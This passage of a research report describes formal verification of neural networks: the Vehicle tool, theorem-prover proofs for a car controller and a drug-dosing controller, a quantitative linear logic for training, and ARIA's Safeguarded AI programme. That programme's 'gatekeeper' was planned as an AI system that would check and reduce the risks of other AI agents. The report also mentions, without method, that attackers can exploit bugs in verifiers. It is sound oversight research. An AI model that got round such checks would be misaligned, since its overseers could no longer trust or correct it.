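Vehicle grew out of AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"), a project funded by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The University of Strathclyde dates its grant from December 2020 to November 2023. Heriot-Watt led the project, with the MSP group and the University of Edinburgh as co-hosts, and AISEC's team page lists Atkey as the investigator from Strathclyde. According to AISEC's project page, the researchers planned to use types to write safety and security contracts directly into AI programs. They intended to test the approach on autonomous vehicles and chatbots.

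According to the contribution statement in the 2025 paper, Atkey and Kokke developed the concept and analysis with Daggitt and Komendantskaya, helped by Luca Arnaboldi. Daggitt and Kokke wrote the software with help from Atkey and Natalia Slusarz, and Atkey prepared the manuscript with two others. Kokke was in the MSP group at the time of the 2022 paper but had moved to Well-Typed, a London company, by 2025. Daggitt began the work at Heriot-Watt and is now at the University of Western Australia, and Komendantskaya works at Southampton and Heriot-Watt.

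Vehicle is a joint project to which the MSP group contributed much of the design and some of the code. In a June 2026 talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) counted 22 contributors from seven universities. He named the research division of the oilfield company Schlumberger and the theorem-proving company Imandra as users, and listed a drone controller and a network intrusion detector among the applications.

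### Four theorem provers and a drug controller

The most substantial recent results come from partners outside Strathclyde. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification...* (August 2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues extended Vehicle to export specifications to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda. Atkey is not among the paper's seven authors, who work at Western Australia, Heriot-Watt, Southampton, Copenhagen, Karlsruhe and Imandra.

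They proved the car's safety in all four systems. Each export needed fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler, plus a supporting library in the theorem prover. The code connecting Vehicle to training software and verifiers is about 64,000 lines long, so sharing it between theorem provers saves a great deal of work. Only the Agda and Rocq exports use the stored verification results, so a user of Isabelle/HOL or Imandra has to make sure that the proof still refers to the current network.

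The choice of theorem prover matters for systems that change continuously. Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, while Rocq has extensive libraries for calculus. Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq's libraries for a second case study, a simulated device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. A neural network computes each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

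In the model, the concentration due to a single dose rises to a peak and then decays. If kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, the peak comes at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The property ψ for this device is:

```
current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit
```

The model also requires doses to be far enough apart that each peaks before the next is given. The drug from earlier doses is already declining when a new dose arrives, so the total cannot exceed the current concentration plus the new peak. Induction on the number of doses extends this bound to treatment of any length.

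Because the peak is proportional to the dose, Rocq can handle all the exponentials and derivatives, leaving Marabou only linear inequalities to check. In one example, the safe limit is 30 and each unit of the drug adds about 0.0415 to the peak. If the current concentration is 20, the network may give at most about 240 units.

The network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues trained it with Vehicle and used Marabou to confirm that it met its specification. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. As far as they know, it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

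The property verified in the printed code does not quite imply the one in the theorem, which shows how exactly the tools have to match. Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification because of Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities. The adapted version requires every dose to be positive, and to be less than 0.001 units when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. A patient exactly at the limit could therefore exceed it by up to 0.00004, which is medically meaningless but forbidden by ψ.

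Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) describe the same case study more fully in *Vancomycert*. They trained their controller on synthetic data and treated the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. The Rocq argument covers any positive, unequal values of kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time. The guarantee does not cover a patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly than the chosen values imply. The theorem also concerns only overdose, so a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

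### Trust, rounding and missing formulas

In each of these proofs, the theorem prover checks the reasoning about the car or the patient but assumes that the network satisfies ψ. Users therefore have to trust Marabou and Vehicle's compiler as well as the prover's kernel. By 2025 Daggitt and colleagues had proved in Agda that the translations into loss functions and verifier queries preserve a specification's meaning, but they had not proved this for the export to theorem provers. The 2026 paper gives a written proof for the main step of that export, assuming that the type checker and related components are correct.

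The verifier is a larger worry. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) notes that verifiers have bugs and rounding errors that an attacker can exploit, and that they are too complex to verify directly. It proposes that programs containing neural networks carry proofs of their own safety, including evidence from the verifier that a simpler program can check. This extends *proof-carrying code*, a term George Necula coined in the 1990s for programs that come with checkable proofs.

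Marabou can already produce such evidence. When a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some multiples of the inequalities always add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. A certificate records the multipliers for every case Marabou considered, so the checker only has to do the arithmetic. The first checker was an unverified C++ program. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote one in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. Vehicle does not yet use these certificates, but doing so would remove most of the need to trust Marabou.

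Rounding is harder to deal with. Vehicle's specifications treat a network as a function on real numbers, while actual networks use numbers with 4 to 32 bits of precision. A car controller whose exact output is just inside the permitted range might, after rounding, produce one just outside it. Proving a slightly stricter bound would leave a margin for such errors, but someone would still have to show that the errors are smaller than that margin. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the query standard, has a formal semantics written in Agda, with a separate definition for networks over the real numbers. This makes clear which arithmetic a result applies to, but a proof about real numbers still doesn't automatically hold for the network running on a chip.

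Network size also limits the method. Verifiers can handle millions of neurons only on favourable problems, and large language models have billions of parameters or more. Faster solvers might narrow that gap, but someone would still have to write a specification. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision, where correctness has no clear definition. It is therefore largely unsuitable for chatbots, one of AISEC's two intended applications.

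Some properties of such systems can be written as formulas. *Robustness*, for example, requires that a small change to the input cause only a small change in the output. But a robust chatbot can still give dangerous advice, and nobody knows how to write "give no dangerous advice" as inequalities between a language model's inputs and outputs.

Daggitt and colleagues suggest designing systems so that people can state and verify the safety-critical requirements without constraining how the network meets its other goals. For example, a hospital could put a verified dose limit between a language model and an infusion pump. The proof would cover the dose, but not the model's diagnosis or its choice of drug.

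## The Safeguarded AI programme and a logic for training networks

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. ARIA described its original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. This required a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system that an AI would control, such as a power grid. A specification would define acceptable behaviour, for example by limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A *proof certificate* would give evidence, which a computer could easily check, that the AI meets the specification when it acts on the world model. Theorists would design languages for writing the models, specifications and certificates. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to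 develop the machine learning, and other teams would try the results on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA changed the programme's direction in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled the machine learning competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to tooling. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to produce open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents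 write verified software, starting with cybersecurity.

The change also affected the category theorists, although accounts differ on how much. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a November 2025 post on the blog Azimuth, Baez reported that ARIA had cut all but a few teams off from the main project and left the excluded teams free to do what they liked. Baez was not part of the programme and apologised for any errors. When Ammann took over, ARIA announced that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives had not changed. Both accounts could be true, since a team can keep its grant after the main project stops depending on its results. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed, but did not say whether the closed projects had ended early.

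Strathclyde's "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML" was among the active projects. It began in September 2024, and Atkey works on it with Komendantskaya, Radu Mardare and Matteo Capucci. It concerns the part of Vehicle that turns a written requirement into a loss function for training.

### The trouble with "and"

A *differentiable logic* translates logical statements into smooth numerical functions, so that a network can be trained to satisfy them. Each statement gets a number for how true it is, and each logical word, such as "and", becomes an operation on those numbers. It is hard to find operations that work well in training and still obey the laws of logic.

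Suppose that higher numbers mean "more true", that 1 counts as true, and that a requirement has two parts with values 1 and 2. The obvious way to interpret "and" is to take the minimum, because a combined requirement is only as true as its weaker part. Here the minimum is 1, and it stays at 1 if the second part rises to 2.1 or falls to 1.9, so training gets no signal about the second part. The same weights usually affect both parts, so an update that improves the first may worsen the second, and the loss will not reflect this until the second part becomes the weaker one.

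DL2, a differentiable logic from 2019, avoids this by giving each statement a penalty, which is 0 if the statement is true, and adding the penalties of statements joined by "and", so that violations of both parts contribute to the loss. But "A and A" has twice the penalty of A, and the training signal disappears as soon as a statement becomes true. The theory behind DL2 guarantees that a network satisfies its requirement when the loss is exactly 0, which hardly ever happens in practice.

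Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that some compromise is unavoidable. No reading of "and" can satisfy all of these conditions:

- "A and A" has the same value as A.
- The grouping of a chain of "and"s makes no difference.
- Raising either part always raises the value of the whole.

They gave up associativity in the operation they designed for a logic called STL. This is awkward for a programming language, because a compiler could change the loss by moving brackets.

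### Quantitative linear logic

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, gave up the condition on "A and A" instead. They released a first version in May 2026. Their starting point was linear logic, which already keeps track of how often a proof uses each assumption. They read "and" as:

```
a and b  =  (a⁻ᵖ + b⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p)
```

The number p sets the *hardness* of the operation. For a = 1 and b = 2, the results are:

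| Hardness p | Value of "a and b" | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.015 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

The slope in b is how much the result rises when b rises slightly. At p = 1 it is 1/9, so training still gets a signal about the part that is already doing better. The slope in a is 4/9, so the weaker part gets four times as much. As p grows, the result approaches the minimum of a and b, and the signal from b fades. The drawback of a small p is that "1 and 1" comes to only 0.5 at p = 1, while ordinary logic gives 1. At p = 10 it comes to 0.93.

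Linear logic has another "and", which combines independent statements. Here it is ordinary multiplication, and Capucci and colleagues chose their formula to work with it. Proofs in linear logic rely on multiplication distributing over the logic's "or", as it does over addition in arithmetic. The family of operations above, together with its counterpart for "or", has this property.

For training, they take minus the logarithm of each value, so that a value of 1 becomes a loss of 0 and higher values become negative losses. Multiplication turns into addition, and the soft "and" turns into log-sum-exp, which machine learning engineers already use. The logical loss is then the same kind of quantity as the usual loss for wrong predictions, so adding the two makes sense.

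### What the theorems establish

Proofs in this logic also have values, which Capucci and colleagues compare to exchange rates. If a pizza costs 5 euros, the step from one euro to a pizza has the value 1/5. If a pound buys 1.2 euros, joining the two steps gives a proof from one pound to a pizza, and the value of that proof is 1.2 × 1/5 = 0.24. The *provability* of a statement is the highest value any proof of it can have.

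A *cut* joins two proofs through an intermediate statement, as the euro joins the pound to the pizza. Mathematicians use cuts when they prove a lemma and then apply it. By the paper's *cut-elimination* theorem, any proof with cuts can be turned into one without them whose value is at least as high. A proof without cuts contains only pieces of the statement it proves, so a computer can find a statement's provability by checking finitely many proofs. The theorem also implies that a false statement has provability 0, so the logic is consistent. Janis Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised the logic and its cut-elimination proof in Rocq.

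Cut-elimination is a standard test of whether a set of rules deserves to be called a logic, and it has no direct bearing on neural networks. The *adequacy* theorem makes that connection. It treats a network's outputs as basic statements, each with a value, and says that for any requirement built from them:

```
provability of the requirement  =  e^(−loss)
```

In the example with values 1 and 2, the loss at p = 1 is 0.405, so the best proof of the requirement from the network's outputs has the value e^(−0.405) = 0.667. DL2's guarantee covers only a loss of exactly 0, whereas this theorem gives every loss a logical meaning. Lowering the loss always raises the provability, which explains why it should help. The theorem requires one rule beyond those of the basic logic, and Capucci and colleagues call the status of that rule their most pressing puzzle.

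A low loss doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the requirement in the ordinary yes-or-no sense. At p = 1 the logic's "or" is addition, so two statements with values of 0.6, both too low to count as true, combine to give 1.2, which is high enough to count as true. Engineers can avoid this error by recalculating the loss after training with the exact minimum and maximum. The recalculated loss is 0 or less if and only if the requirement holds for the given input.

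The more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only requirements without quantifiers such as "for every" over a continuous range, so it applies to one input at a time. The safety property of the car in a crosswind must hold for every pair of sensor readings, and the usual robustness requirement for an image classifier covers every small change to a picture. Training handles such requirements outside the logic by searching near each example for the input that violates the requirement most, but this search can miss violations.

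*On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (Capucci, 2024) explored reading quantifiers as kinds of average, and the 2026 paper proposes to develop this idea using integrals. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing work on a formal treatment. An average suits training because every input contributes to it. A safety proof needs a stricter quantifier, because a single dangerous input has no weight in an integral. Capucci and colleagues therefore hope to give each variable its own hardness, so that a requirement could combine an average over the training data with a strict "for every" over the changes to each example.

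### Tests on small image classifiers

In a companion paper, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether the logic trains better networks. They compared it with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics, which use truth values between 0 and 1. Capucci and Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers, so the evaluation was not independent.

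They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes and shoes (Fashion-MNIST) and 340 photographs of dice. They then tested each network in two ways. An attack program searched for small changes to an image that would break the requirement, and Marabou had 30 seconds per image to try to prove that no such change existed. The table gives the percentage of test images for which Marabou found a proof, averaged over five training runs. Where Flinkow and colleagues tried several settings of a logic, the table gives the best result.

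| Requirement | Ordinary training | DL2 | STL | Quantitative linear logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: correct label always scores highest | 0 | 10.4 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Fashion: correct label always scores highest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.2 |
| Fashion: never confuse clothing with footwear | 19.0 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 97.4 |
| Dice: never report two opposite faces | 12.4 | 13.5 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| Dice: report exactly one of each opposite pair | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
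| Digits: correct label scores above a threshold | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Fashion: correct label scores above a threshold | 0 | 15.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The new logic did far better than its rivals on the first three requirements. On the clothing requirement, its worst setting reached 87.2%. Fuzzy logics scored no higher than 13% wherever Flinkow and colleagues tried them.

The results don't support the paper's claim that the logic is consistently better than every other. The logic tied exactly with STL on both threshold requirements, which is unsurprising because those requirements contain no "and" or "or", and the two logics treat a simple comparison the same way. On the first dice requirement, its lead was half a percentage point, and STL was ahead when both logics had their parameter set to 1 or to 5. On the second, the gap of about 4 points was much smaller than the variation between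 training runs, and there were only 68 test images.

The large improvements also vary widely. The 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and Marabou timed out on another 30% of images. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.1% on the digits and from 87.4% to 84.4% in the best clothing run.

The attack results show that a weak test can make networks look nearly secure when they are not. Networks trained on digits with one fuzzy logic withstood attacks on 94.7% of images, but Marabou could not verify them on any image. The attack program had used the same fuzzy logic to guide its search, and that logic gives little guidance once a requirement holds. When Flinkow and colleagues guided the attack with quantitative linear logic instead, the same networks withstood it on only 0.3% of images.

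Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments "purely demonstrative". They kept the networks tiny so that Marabou could verify them, but verification still took almost nine days of computing. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new "and" and how much from allowing losses below 0, which continues to provide a training signal after a requirement is met. They also have not proved how low the loss must be to guarantee that verification succeeds. Such a bound would be valuable because calculating a loss takes far less computation than running a verifier.

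### Separately funded projects

Some people from the MSP group have had separate funding for related projects that do not belong to Strathclyde. Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs held an ARIA grant through the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) for "True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total". Its goal was a type theory for categorical programming that would let programmers work directly with the structures of category theory and have a type checker catch their mistakes. ARIA listed the project as closed by August 2026. According to Baez's Azimuth post, Master was also due to build an example application for the main project, using coloured Petri nets. These are diagrams in which tokens carrying data move between places, and they can represent processes such as goods passing through a supply chain.

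Capucci has a second ARIA project as an independent researcher, "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A theory of specification languages", which was still active in August. It belongs to the part of the programme that continued after the change of course. That part centres on a general framework for building systems out of smaller ones, developed by David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK. Capucci studies the languages in which people state what such systems must do.

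In April 2026, Capucci and Myers released a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that never rises as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding one for a large system is hard, so it would help to build one from functions for the system's parts. Capucci and Myers approach this through *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part is guaranteed to behave well as long as its neighbours do. Ammann includes the paper in the revised thesis's reading list.

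Myers, Capucci, Sophie Libkind, Jason Brown and others were also supposed to write a text of about 300 pages by September 2026 explaining how the whole system works. In August ARIA still described a "dissertation-length definition" of the programme's languages as an intended output.

The AI for Math project on proof tactics is also separate from Strathclyde. A tactic is a small program that builds part of a proof inside an interactive theorem prover, so the user doesn't have to write out every step. Better tactics would reduce the work of producing proofs without adding to what users must trust.
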